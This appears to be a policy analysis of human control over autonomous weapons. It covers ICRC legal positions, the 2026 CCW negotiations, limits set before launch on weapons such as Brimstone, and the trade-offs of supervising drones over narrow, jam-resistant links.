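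In the law of armed conflict, "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, and jamming is a military circumstance. An army that expects jamming could therefore argue that supervision is not feasible and that a self-destruct timer is enough. The ICRC partly counters this argument by holding that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. If a cable-guided drone can reach the target, the commander may have to use it. This duty has less effect a hundred kilometres behind the front, where no cable reaches.

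A timer is a weak substitute for an operator. It limits how long the weapon can make mistakes, but it will not prevent a strike on a bus that drives into view three minutes into a ten-minute search. The draft wording requires the weapon to stop working once it "no longer serves the military purpose" of its launch, but does not specify how a drone out of contact could detect that.

The wording also doesn't require a weapon to shut down when its link fails. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines came closer, requiring unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. A one-hour limit would make no difference to a V2U, which can't fly for longer than that. A limit of a few minutes would matter, but it would also remove much of what armies want from a weapon that keeps searching under jamming.

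### Three kinds of unpredictability

Critics call these weapons unpredictable for several reasons, and testing helps with some much more than with others.

A weapon is unreliable if it does not do what its designers built it to do, for example because a fuse fails or a tracker jumps from one vehicle to another. Engineers can measure reliability through repeated trials. If a weapon completes 300 independent trials without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent under the conditions they tested.

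A weapon may also work as designed in surroundings that nobody foresaw. Suppose that a drone's recognition software wrongly classes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets. If the drone inspects two civilian vehicles during its search, and errors are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one is about 2 per cent. If it inspects 200, the chance is about 87 per cent. Trials that measure the error rate can't establish how many civilian vehicles will be on the road on the day of an attack. The enemy can also alter the surroundings and may try to deceive the weapon. The ICRC argues that, for such reasons, weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

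The third difficulty is that often nobody can say which features of an image make machine-learning software report a tank, since the software picks up patterns from example images. Ukrainian officials could read in the Zaporizhzhia drone's code which kinds of object it would attack. But a list that includes "propane tank" does not show which water heaters or rubbish bins the software would also classify as propane tanks. With a simpler weapon that homes on a particular radar signal, an engineer can use that rule to predict what the weapon will do in untested cases. Without a known rule, good test results are a weaker guide to how the software will classify unfamiliar images. If the software goes on learning after launch, the tests were done on an earlier version of the weapon. For this reason, the ICRC holds that a change in how a weapon selects targets calls for a new legal review.

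The ICRC says its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would likely cover machine-learning weapons and certain swarms. Read broadly, this would include much of today's target-recognition software. The case for banning software that changes during an attack is strong, but it is less clear for software frozen before launch, which ordinarily gives the same answer to the same image and has an error rate its makers can measure in a defined setting. The ICRC asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty" about effects but does not say what error rate would meet that standard. A ban could cover a few experimental weapons or most AI drones, depending on where states set the threshold.

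A working link would do little about a faulty fuse. It would help most with the other two problems, because an operator watching the video could see the bus or notice that the supposed tank is a bin.

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from public sources to examine how far human control had already weakened. Manufacturers generally presented these weapons as needing a person's approval to strike, but Bode and Watts found it increasingly uncertain how much control operators had over specific targeting decisions. They also raised concerns about the use of such weapons against people and in populated areas. Public sources, many of them from manufacturers, are better evidence of what a weapon might be able to do than of how crews use it, so the study is stronger evidence that safeguards have weakened than that machines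 have chosen victims. The ICRC cites it among its evidence that armies are using autonomy against more kinds of target.

That trend departs from older practice. The ICRC says that armies have used most autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, usually away from civilians, and that an operator has supervised almost all of them in real time. Critics want to make these practices law before armies abandon them.

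### Escalation, responsibility and dignity

Other objections would remain even if a weapon passed its tests. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the German political scientist Frank Sauer and the physicist Jürgen Altmann warn that the software of rival autonomous weapons could interact in ways that neither side had been able to test, and could escalate a crisis before people had time to understand it. They compare this with the sudden crashes that trading algorithms have caused on stock markets. However, a government may have no way to halt drones that are out of contact, as an exchange can halt trading.

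No one has yet shown that a war started or spread in this way, and a slow drone that can destroy one truck seems unlikely to start one. The danger is more plausible at sea or in the air during a crisis, when one mistaken attack on a warship could bring retaliation. Military targets are also easiest to distinguish from civilians there, so a rule based only on protecting civilians could permit the weapons that worry Sauer most.

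The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if a sufficiently autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, who did not choose the act, and pointless to blame the machine. Horowitz holds that the commander and the operator remain responsible. The ICRC agrees that people remain accountable, and under its description of activation, the user is answerable for every strike that follows.

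This deals with part of Sparrow's problem, because a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded street can hardly claim ignorance of the danger. But criminal guilt normally depends on what a person knew or intended, and a commander who took reasonable care might not have known about a hidden flaw in the recognition software. The state would still be responsible for what its armed forces did, though perhaps nobody would stand trial. The ICRC's practical concern is that it is hard to hold anyone to account if nobody can explain why a weapon struck.

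Critics also object on grounds of human dignity, an objection that better accuracy does not answer. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines have neither morality nor mortality and should not have the power of life and death over people. In 2021 the ICRC likewise objected to reducing a human life to sensor data. It added that a person can show mercy by choosing not to kill even when the law would allow it, but software cannot.

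Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly ask whether a soldier killed by an artillery crew who never saw him died with more dignity. The usual answer is that somebody at least decided to shell that position at that moment. How much this matters is a moral judgement that drone trials cannot settle. The dignity argument weighs most heavily against weapons that target people directly. The ICRC notes that people who object to death by algorithm often leave unclear whether they would rule out every autonomous weapon or only those that target people. Its legal paper sets ethics aside and relies on the rules of war.

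### What defenders of existing law reply

Russia contends that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. The ICRC lends this position some support by saying that existing law already forbids weapons with unpredictable effects and that a rigorous legal review should lead states to many of the limits the ICRC proposes. This raises the question of why states should negotiate a treaty.

The ICRC argues that states read the existing rules differently and that a common text would give armies and manufacturers certainty. A sceptic may doubt that governments that disagree about the old rules will agree on new ones. The history of landmine rules supports both views. States adopted restrictions in 1980, tightened them in 1996, and in 1997 most agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. Casualties fell greatly, but the United States, Russia and China stayed outside the ban, and the ICRC concedes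 that military powers are reluctant to give up these mines before their potential adversaries do.

The ICRC's preferred precedent is the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed before anyone had fielded them. It is too late to do the same for autonomous weapons aimed at objects, but it may not be too late for those aimed at people. In its revised paper, the ICRC still maintained that current practice was to use autonomous weapons against objects.

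Another reply is that no rule requires human judgement at the moment of attack. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, both military lawyers, argued in "Out of the Loop" (2013) that a weapon is not unlawful merely because no human takes part in the final engagement. In their view, legality depends on whether the attacker, in deciding to launch, can comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

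The ICRC is closer to its opponents on control than the public argument suggests. In its 2024 submission, it accepts that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon at every stage, but says that the law does require control over the weapon's effects. It places the legal judgement at activation, which may be many minutes before the strike. The two sides still disagree about how much a commander has to know at launch. Both could accept an order to attack any tank of a certain type in an empty valley within ten minutes, but the ICRC would not accept an order to attack any armed man in a village, however well the software performed in trials.

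So the reply about the moment of attack refutes the claim that a severed link makes every autonomous attack illegal. It is a much weaker defence of weapons that search among civilians, because nobody could make the necessary judgement beforehand either.

### The negotiations in December 2026

Most formal talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines and blinding lasers. Its member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. A group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2016. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025), which left open whether the result would be legally binding.

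The GGE on LAWS's shared draft, *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally describes these weapons much as the US directive does. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) reported a complaint that the text lacked language on predictability and reliability that the group had agreed on earlier.

Support for moving to negotiations grew during a week-long session in March 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, counted more than 40 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft at the start and more than 70 by the end, after a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, noted that 66 of these states were parties to the convention.

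In August the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft as reflecting where states had come to agree. But the ICRC still wanted to add two of its most important demands, a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The same month, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, renewed a 2023 appeal for states to agree on rules by the end of 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their warning that the world was close to crossing a moral red line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". According to a UN transcript, the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

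The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia relied on existing law and raised procedural objections. Jurist reports that the 128 parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Three days after the conference, Spoljaric (2026) told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control.

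Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count from halfway through the conference. Jurist describes the 98 states as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, a looser standard than the support claimed in the headline.

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024. The United States voted for both, but in November 2025 it joined Russia and three other states in opposing another resolution in committee, where 156 states supported it. These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly could open its own treaty talks. The resulting treaty could include most states but leave out those whose armies are most likely to use the weapons.

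Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed the subject when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement. Even if both governments confirmed it, each could say that a commander who launches a drone with no link has been involved in the decision.

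## The case for human control through limits set before launch

Supporters of limits set before launch argue that a commander can exercise the judgement that matters before launching a drone with no link, if the order tightly restricts what the drone may do. An order to attack vehicles somewhere beyond the river leaves most of the choice to software. The commander decides much more by ordering the drone to attack one air-defence radar in a marked valley within ten minutes, and otherwise to crash into a lake. Jamming cannot undo that decision, because the drone already carries its instructions.

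### What the law asks for, and when

The legal case depends on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The article sets out the precautions an attacker must take. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that it requires an analysis but not human judgement in targeting decisions, and that weapons may one day carry out this analysis as well as people or better. He adds that states disagree widely on whether a person must select the target, so nobody can say that the law already forbids leaving this to a machine.

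The case for limits before launch requires less than Jensen's argument, because a commander who sets limits still does the analysis personally, only earlier, whereas Jensen would let software do it. The commander's approach also fits the treaty better, since the treaty places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and people normally plan beforehand. Schmitt and Thurnher's argument that legality depends on the decision to launch also supports this approach. In a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes, the British government took the broader view that human control comes from "the cumulative effect of multiple safeguards" during a weapon's development and use. On that view, a boundary or a timer would contribute something to human control, alongside testing and training.

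States' failure to agree that a human must choose each target is weak support for this case, though, because they have not agreed to do without that choice either. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) cites the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 under which the principles of humanity still protect people in cases no treaty covers. The ICRC takes the clause to mean that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty bans it.

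### The SIPRI and ICRC scheme

Boulanin and colleagues wrote their study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC after a 2019 workshop where participants examined fictional autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Some participants thought better technology would eventually solve the legal problems, and others thought the law itself limits autonomy, but they agreed on three kinds of control.

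Controls on the weapon restrict what it may attack, where, for how long and with what explosive effect, and shut it down if it strays outside those limits. To control its surroundings, an army can limit the weapon's use to places without civilians, close an area to civilian ships and aircraft, or put up barriers and warnings. Controls on how people work with the weapon include training, supervision and a way to intervene. Together, these controls have to leave the user reasonably certain about the weapon's effects, and the use of force has to reflect the user's own judgement and intent.

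An army that expects to lose the link can still apply the first two kinds of control and train its crews, but it can't count on supervision. Boulanin and colleagues write that an enemy may jam the link, and that this possibility makes restrictions on targets and a fail-safe more important. But they find it hard to see how controls on the weapon alone could ensure lawful attacks in most combat, and they expect that users will need all three kinds in nearly every case. They accept that users might do without supervision in narrow circumstances, when the weapon attacks only objects and the other controls make it sufficiently certain that no protected person or object is at risk. A warship could be a suitable target, but not a bridge, whose status depends on who is using it.

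The same study gives reasons not to expect too much of supervisors. People pay poor attention to machines that usually work. After American Patriot air-defence batteries fired on friendly aircraft in 2003, their commander described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Supervision also takes a lot of people. Under one formula in the study, ten drones with one warhead each would need 21 people: one per vehicle, one per payload and a safety officer. A planner with a map and an hour may well judge better than a tired supervisor with a few seconds, although the planner will not know about a bus that arrives later.

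Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute" for control "in use". Her argument is persuasive against relying on choices that programmers made years before. It is weaker against relying on limits that a commander sets minutes before launch, with current information about the situation on the ground, because the joint study counts activation as the start of use.

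### How a weapon enforces its limits

Brimstone, a British air-launched missile that entered service in 2005, combines several limits set before launch. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006) lists the data the missile needs: the target's position, the distances at which to start searching, stop searching and self-destruct, and the pattern of attack. People choose the search area, which CSIS calls a "kill box", and the kind of vehicle to attack. The missile then searches the area and selects a target using its own radar. Mulholland, a Royal Air Force squadron leader, listed a data link only as a possible future improvement, so the original Brimstone doesn't fit the joint study's claim that people directly supervise all existing autonomous weapons.

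To enforce a geographic boundary, the onboard computer repeatedly compares the weapon's estimated position with stored coordinates and blocks an attack when the weapon is outside the boundary. A weapon just inside the boundary can often detect targets well beyond it, so the computer can also check the target's estimated position. According to Army Technology, crews can set Brimstone to stop searching beyond a given area or to accept a target only within one. They can also keep it from searching until it has passed a certain point, so that it can fly over friendly troops.

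Boundaries can also be vertical. At a 2016 ICRC expert meeting, a speaker described the MU90, a torpedo that hunts submarines by itself after launch but will not operate above a set depth, which should keep it away from surface ships. Another speaker warned that limits on targets do not limit the route. A ground robot with strict rules about what to attack might still drive through a village to reach its target.

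A timer stops the search or disarms the weapon after a set period. Some sea mines shut down after a fixed number of weeks, while others stay active until the battery fails, a limit that is not based on any judgement about when ships will pass.

Target profiles can be broad or narrow. The Brimstone of 2006 was meant for tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air-defence vehicles. A weapon that homes on the signal of one type of military radar has a narrower profile, and one that accepts any truck has a much broader one. Narrowing the profile usually reduces mistaken attacks, but the weapon also ignores more real targets, such as a tank under camouflage netting.

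A cap on the number of attacks needs only a counter that locks the weapon after the last permitted strike. A drone that destroys itself with its only warhead already has a cap of one. Brimstone crews set the cap by choosing how many missiles to fire, and against a column of vehicles each missile targets a different vehicle in the sequence. A cap limits the damage faulty software can do, but the first attack may still be on the wrong target.

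Planners can decide before launch how a weapon will end its flight if it doesn't find a target. The Brimstone missile destroys itself at a preset distance. The shells of the C-RAM, a gun that defends bases against rockets and mortar bombs, also self-destruct if they miss. Self-destruction is less attractive for Storm Shadow, an Anglo-French cruise missile that weighs 1,300 kilograms, because the wreckage could kill people below, so planners give it a crash point instead. As it nears the target, Storm Shadow climbs, uncovers an infrared camera and compares the view with a stored image. If it can't find the target and the risk to the surroundings is high, it can fly on to the crash point. Nobody can redirect it or order it to self-destruct after launch. Storm Shadow is not an autonomous weapon under the US definition because planners have already chosen its target, but a drone that searches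 for targets could use the same rule.

A weapon that has to work under jamming needs limits that depend on place, time and target, rather than a rule that it destroy itself whenever it loses contact. FlightGlobal's *MBDA looking at improvements including battle damage assessment capability* describes a Storm Shadow test in California in October 2002 in which a transmitter on the test range drifted off its frequency. After more than four seconds without contact, the range's safety rules triggered a command that ended the flight. Those rules applied only to the test, but if the missile followed them in war, any jammer that broke contact for five seconds would bring it down.

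In the Royal Air Force's 2005 trials, 21 of 22 Brimstones hit. With so few firings, the true hit rate under those conditions could plausibly have been between about 77 and nearly 100 per cent. Mulholland doesn't report how often the radar mistook a civilian lorry for an armoured vehicle, which matters more for judging whether a box is safe. In 2007 the air force urgently asked for a version that could also home on a laser spot, so that someone could mark the target. This suggests that searching a box by radar alone did not suit every mission, even though the limits worked as designed.

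### How much a smaller area helps

A simple formula shows what the limits achieve:

Expected wrongful attacks = look-alike objects per square kilometre × square kilometres searched × false-positive rate

Suppose an area has four civilian trucks per square kilometre and the software wrongly classes 1 per cent of them as targets. A weapon that searches 50 square kilometres will inspect 200 trucks and wrongly attack two of them on average. If its search is limited to two square kilometres, it will inspect eight trucks and make about one wrongful attack in every 12 or 13 missions. This calculation assumes that the weapon inspects each truck once and can attack every time it identifies a target. A drone with one warhead can attack only once, but in the larger area it would still probably attack a civilian truck if it found no real target first.

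A small area helps most when the commander knows roughly where the enemy is. Suppose three tanks are present and the software recognises 90 per cent of tanks, so it should find 2.7 on average. In the large area, the two expected false alarms make up 43 per cent of everything the software would class as a target. If all three tanks are inside the small area, false alarms make up only 3 per cent, because most of the trucks are outside it.

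But the limit has to apply to the whole operation. Twenty-five drones that each search a separate box of two square kilometres cover 50 square kilometres together, and the expected number of wrongful attacks is again two. Brimstone's area mode spreads a salvo of up to 12 missiles over different search areas. A commander who approved each box separately could find every one acceptable without noticing the total.

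### When the boundary moves or civilians cross it

A weapon can stay within its boundary only as accurately as it can measure its own position. An enemy who spoofs its satellite receiver can shift the whole search area, and the computer will enforce the boundary in the wrong place. A circle of two square kilometres is only 1.6 kilometres across, so a position error larger than that moves the search entirely outside the approved ground. If the shifted search area falls on an industrial district with 100 trucks per square kilometre, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.08 to two, as high as in the large search.

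Supporters reply that a weapon need not rely on a single source of position. CSIS says Storm Shadow combines satellite positioning with terrain measurements and inertial navigation, which tracks the missile's own movements. The German Taurus missile uses four independent navigation systems, according to DW's *Why Ukraine wants Germany's Taurus missiles* (2024). A computer can compare such sources and block an attack if they disagree by more than a set distance. Storm Shadow's final image check is a further safeguard, and The War Zone's *Crashed Storm Shadow Missile Falls Into Russian Hands* notes that radio jamming does not affect it. This answers the objection fairly well for missiles that cost millions. It is less convincing for cheap drones, although Russia's use of stored terrain images on its Geran drones suggests that the price of a second source is falling. A timer that runs on the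 weapon's own clock is harder to fool, and ending the search after three minutes limits the harm even if the weapon is in the wrong place.

Civilians can also enter a correctly chosen area after launch. The formula uses the number of trucks present during the search, which the commander can only estimate. If 30 trucks carrying evacuees drove into the small area, the expected number of wrongful attacks would rise from 0.08 to 0.38. Without a link, operators might not learn of the trucks' arrival in time to cancel the attack, and the drone keeps the boundary it had at launch. The C-RAM avoids part of this problem because its computer receives constant updates on civilian flights and works out where it may fire. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting said that it had caused no reported civilian harm in 11 years.

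Supporters reply that artillery shells carry the same risk, and that the important factor is how long the weapon operates without human control. Brimstone flies faster than sound and the original version had a maximum range of 20 kilometres, so its flight lasts roughly a minute. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers one kilometre in that time, and a planner can allow for that distance. The Harpy NG, an advanced model of the radar-hunting Harpy, can stay in the air for nine hours. A source that Jensen quotes suggests that weapons like it could be a model for control without human monitoring, because people set limits on their range. That may be reasonable when the target profile is as narrow as an enemy radar signal, but it would be a poor model for a drone that looks for trucks, because no estimate of traffic stays accurate for nine hours.

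Barriers and warnings can keep some civilians away, and navies can close a stretch of sea. On land, however, armies fenced and marked minefields for decades, and Boulanin and colleagues concede that these measures did not effectively protect civilians.

### What tight limits cost

Every limit also rules out some attacks that the commander would have wanted. This loss is small against a fixed target such as a depot, and often small at sea. If there is one civilian ship per 100 square kilometres that the software might mistake for a warship, and the error rate is again 1 per cent, a missile could search 1,000 square kilometres with only 0.1 expected wrongful attacks. Near the front in Ukraine, crews who use terminal guidance may not need a search area.

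Moving vehicles on land are much harder. A tank at 30 kilometres an hour can be half a kilometre away in any direction one minute after a scout sees it, so a missile that arrives within that minute has to search about 0.8 square kilometres. With four trucks per square kilometre, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.03. A drone that takes ten minutes to arrive has to search about 79 square kilometres, a hundred times as much, and the expected number rises to about three.

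Supporters can reply that the commander should then use a faster weapon, launch from closer or wait for a better sighting. This is sound advice for an air force with Brimstone missiles, but an army that depends on slow, cheap drones has fewer choices. A vehicle moving along a busy road may have left an area small enough to be safe by the time the drone arrives.

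## The case for keeping a human in contact over a narrow link

If a scout still has a moving tank in view, one short message during the flight can give a slow drone the tank's new position. An update one minute before the end of a ten-minute flight cuts the area the drone must search from about 79 square kilometres to about 0.8.

Supporters of a narrow link argue that short messages can often get through when video cannot. Jamming seldom blocks every frequency for an entire flight, and a person needs far less data to approve a target or call off an attack than to fly a drone by its camera. Software can fly the drone and search for targets while a person still decides what to attack.

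A study of command in land forces in The Republic of Agora (2023) takes a similar view of military radio in general. It calls for networks that "degrade gracefully" under constant disruption, and it separates a highly reliable, low-bandwidth network from the high-bandwidth one that carries surveillance data. As jamming got worse, the link to a weapon built on that principle would drop from video to still images, then to short reports, and finally to a code telling the weapon to stop.

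### How much data a decision takes

The sizes below are rounded and depend on how much the software compresses its pictures, but they differ so much that the exact figures hardly matter.

| Content | Approximate size | Time at 10,000 bits per second | Time at 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second of live video | 5,000,000 bits | 8 minutes | 14 hours |
| One small still image | 160,000 bits | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |
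| Target report (type, position, time) | 400 bits | 0.04 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Abort code | 100 bits | 0.01 seconds | 1 second |

An order to abort could in principle be a single bit. Most of the 100 bits identify the weapon and prove that the message is genuine and new, so that an enemy can't forge an order or replay an old one.

A link of 100 bits per second is fast enough to call off an attack but far too slow for a person to approve a target from a still image. That takes about 10,000 bits per second, and raising the rate that far removes much of the link's protection against jamming.

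### Why a slow message is hard to jam

Military radios resist jamming by spreading a message over a much wider band of frequencies than it needs. *Theory of Spread-Spectrum Communications* (Pickholtz, Schilling and Milstein, 1982) sets out the mathematics of one version, in which the transmitter and receiver share a code that looks like a random string of plus and minus ones. The transmitter multiplies each bit of data by a long run of these values, called chips. The receiver multiplies what arrives by the same run, which restores the original bit but scrambles the jammer's signal.

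The benefit comes from how the chips add up. If each bit has n chips, the wanted signal adds up to n times the strength of one chip. The jamming now has random signs, so it partly cancels and adds up to only about √n times its strength. Power is the square of strength, so the signal gains n² in power while the jamming gains n, and the signal ends up n times better off. That improvement is the processing gain, and engineers usually state it in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power:

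Processing gain = 10 log₁₀(W/R)

W is the bandwidth of the spread signal and R is the data rate. In a band 10 megahertz wide, the ratio W/R is 2 (3 dB) for video at 5 megabits per second and 100,000 (50 dB) for an abort code at 100 bits per second. A jammer therefore needs about 50,000 times as much power to block the code as to block the video.

| Data rate | Processing gain | Jamming power needed, relative to video | Reach of a jammer that blocks video from 10 km |
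|---|---|---|---|
| 5 megabits per second | 3 dB | 1 | 10 km |
| 10,000 bits per second | 30 dB | 500 | about 450 m |
| 100 bits per second | 50 dB | 50,000 | about 45 m |

The last column assumes open air, where signal power falls with the square of the distance. Close to the ground, power usually falls faster, so the jammer's reach shrinks less than the table shows.

*EP for Communications*, a US Air Force Academy course text, puts the gain of typical systems at 10 to 60 dB, so 50 dB is high but within the normal range. Only part of that gain is usable against a jammer. *EW 102*, a textbook on electronic warfare, calls this part the jamming margin and calculates it as the processing gain minus the system's losses and the signal-to-noise ratio the receiver needs. If the losses are 3 dB and the receiver needs 10 dB, the abort code has a margin of 37 dB and can get through jamming about 5,000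 times as strong as the wanted signal. The video has a margin of minus 10 dB, so jamming at a tenth of the signal's strength can break it.

The calculation also assumes that both messages use the same transmitter power and antennas, that the jammer spreads its noise evenly over the band, and that the jamming isn't strong enough to overload the receiver. The enemy must not know the code, and the receiver has to stay in almost perfect time with it. A clever jammer won't spread its noise evenly. Pickholtz and colleagues give the example of a radio that hops among 100 frequencies, which has a gain of 20 dB. A jammer that stays on one of those frequencies can still spoil about one bit in a hundred, and at that rate a 100-bit code would arrive intact only 37 per cent of the time. Error-correcting codes largely solve this problem, but they make the message longer.

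It helps a narrow link if the jammer is beside the target, because the jammer then mainly threatens the orders sent to the drone, which are the smallest messages. The link can therefore be designed to carry orders at 100 bits per second and pictures at 10,000.

An enemy can detect a drone when it transmits pictures. Spreading the signal across a wide band of frequencies makes it harder to find, and USAFA explains that a receiver with the code can read such a signal even when it is weaker than the background noise. But the faster the drone sends data, the more power it has to radiate for the same range.

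### Ways to keep a person in the decision

Under the tightest form of supervision, an operator approves each target. The weapon finds a candidate, sends a still image with its position, and circles until the operator answers. If the image takes 16 seconds to send, the operator looks at it for ten seconds and the reply takes one second, the exchange lasts 27 seconds. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels 450 metres in that time, so the software has to keep track of the same truck while it waits. A bus may also pull alongside after the picture was taken. The delay matters much less against a parked launcher or a ship.

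With a veto, the weapon reports a target and attacks after, say, 20 seconds unless the operator objects. This saves the operator work and needs no reply in most cases. But if an image takes 16 seconds to send, the operator has only four seconds to judge it, and if it never arrives, the weapon attacks a target the operator hasn't seen. The designer can make the weapon wait for confirmation that someone has seen the image, but that is close to requiring approval.

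The operator's station can also send a regular "continue" signal, without which the weapon stops. This takes very little data, but it is hard to decide how many missed signals the weapon should tolerate. Suppose the station sends one every ten seconds during a ten-minute search and jamming blocks three in ten at random. If the weapon stops after three misses in a row, there is about a 69 per cent chance that it will stop when nobody wanted it to. If it stops only after six, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, but it can go on attacking for about a minute after the operator has lost contact. Real jamming tends to come in bursts, which makes long gaps more likely than in this example.

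A continue signal shows that the transmitter is working, but not necessarily that anyone is paying attention. One remedy is to make the authority to attack expire unless a person renews it. An operator might allow attacks on air-defence radars in one valley for five minutes, then have to decide again using whatever scouts or other aircraft have reported in the meantime. Each renewal is a short message that the operator can repeat many times, so one gap in the jamming may be enough to get it through. Between renewals, however, the operator has no more control than a commander who set the same limits before launch.

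Relays extend all of these methods. A second aircraft flying high behind the front can pass messages over hills and beyond the horizon, which processing gain cannot do. If a directional antenna on the weapon picks up signals from the relay 100 times as strongly as signals from the jammer's direction, it adds another 20 dB of margin against jamming. Satellites remove the need for a relay aircraft, but their signals are weak and adversaries can jam them, according to a Hoover Institution note on drone swarms. A relay aircraft also adds expense and needs protection, because the enemy can shoot it down.

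### Weapons that already take orders in flight

The US Navy has had a missile of this kind, the Tomahawk Block IV cruise missile, since 2004. NAVAIR, the navy's air systems command, says controllers can use the missile's two-way satellite link to send it to any of 15 stored alternative targets or to new coordinates. Picking one of 15 targets takes four bits, plus the bits needed to prove the order is genuine. The missile can also loiter over an area and send back limited images of damage, according to DVIDS's *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*.

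*Tomahawk demos new cruise missile capabilities* (Tomkins, 2015) describes a test that used most of these functions together. A destroyer launched the missile, which took a picture, sent it to fleet headquarters by satellite and circled while it waited. Controllers in Bahrain then gave it a new aim point on a range off California. Supporters of image-based approval have this kind of sequence in mind, although a missile on an American test range faces an easier radio environment than a drone near the front in Ukraine.

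Smaller weapons can take short orders over Link 16, a radio network that NATO forces share. A 2008 briefing from NAVAIR describes a standard set of messages for directing the weapon, receiving its status reports and settling who controls it. NAVAIR's *NAWCWD engineer leads weapon control to new level* reports that NATO approved a change to the network and that the navy tested the JSOW C-1, a glide weapon with the link, in 2011. The link lets a crew send the weapon the updated position of a moving ship. Kelly (2012), in another navy briefing, lists retargeting and abort in flight among the functions of such weapons.

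The US Air Force tested the same idea in a demonstration called the Weapon Data Link Network. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports more than 140 runs over 12 missions, in which test weapons confirmed information and reported their status as planned. The network lets users update or change a target, or abort the strike. So abort messages for weapons in flight are established technology, at least where the link works.

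The programme closest to supervised searching under jamming was Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), run by the US defence research agency DARPA. It aimed to let drones attack moving targets in contested airspace with less bandwidth and less mental effort for their supervisors, according to DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016). DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes a plan in which the aircraft recommend actions and one supervisor approves or rejects them.

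In three weeks of tests in Arizona in 2018, up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft searched for targets protected by a simulated air-defence network. They began under a mission commander's supervision. When the testers cut communications, the aircraft continued "without live human direction" and engaged both planned targets and ones that appeared during the mission, according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six real and up to 14 simulated aircraft flew four runs. DARPA (2019) says that the aircraft met their objectives even without communications or satellite positioning.

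DARPA's CODE program is mixed evidence for the narrow link. It showed that one person could direct several aircraft using little data, where earlier procedures required at least one operator for each. But if the link failed, the aircraft would carry on without it. DARPA published no count of wrong targets, and the test aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those meant to carry the software later.

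Both CODE and the Tomahawk test also predate the dense jamming of the present war in Ukraine. The Department of Defense's *DoD Command, Control, and Communications (C3) Modernization Strategy*, written for 2020 to 2025, conceded that the department's systems were not keeping pace with the threat after 30 years of focus on operations where nobody contested the airwaves. An army would have to measure for itself how often a 16-second image would get through over a Ukrainian battlefield in 2026.

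### What the weapon does when no message arrives

However robust the link, its designer has to decide what the weapon should do if it loses contact. An enemy can use jamming to stop a weapon that is set to stop when the link is lost, but a weapon that is set to continue will be unsupervised when supervision is most needed.

To illustrate the size of the trade-off, suppose the software proposes 100 targets, 90 lawful and ten civilian, and an operator who sees an image always judges it correctly. The example varies only the share of exchanges that get through from the weapon to the operator and back.

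| Exchanges that get through | Silence means stop | Silence means go |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 81 lawful targets and no civilian objects attacked | 90 lawful targets and 1 civilian object attacked |
| 20 per cent | 18 lawful targets and no civilian objects attacked | 90 lawful targets and 8 civilian objects attacked |

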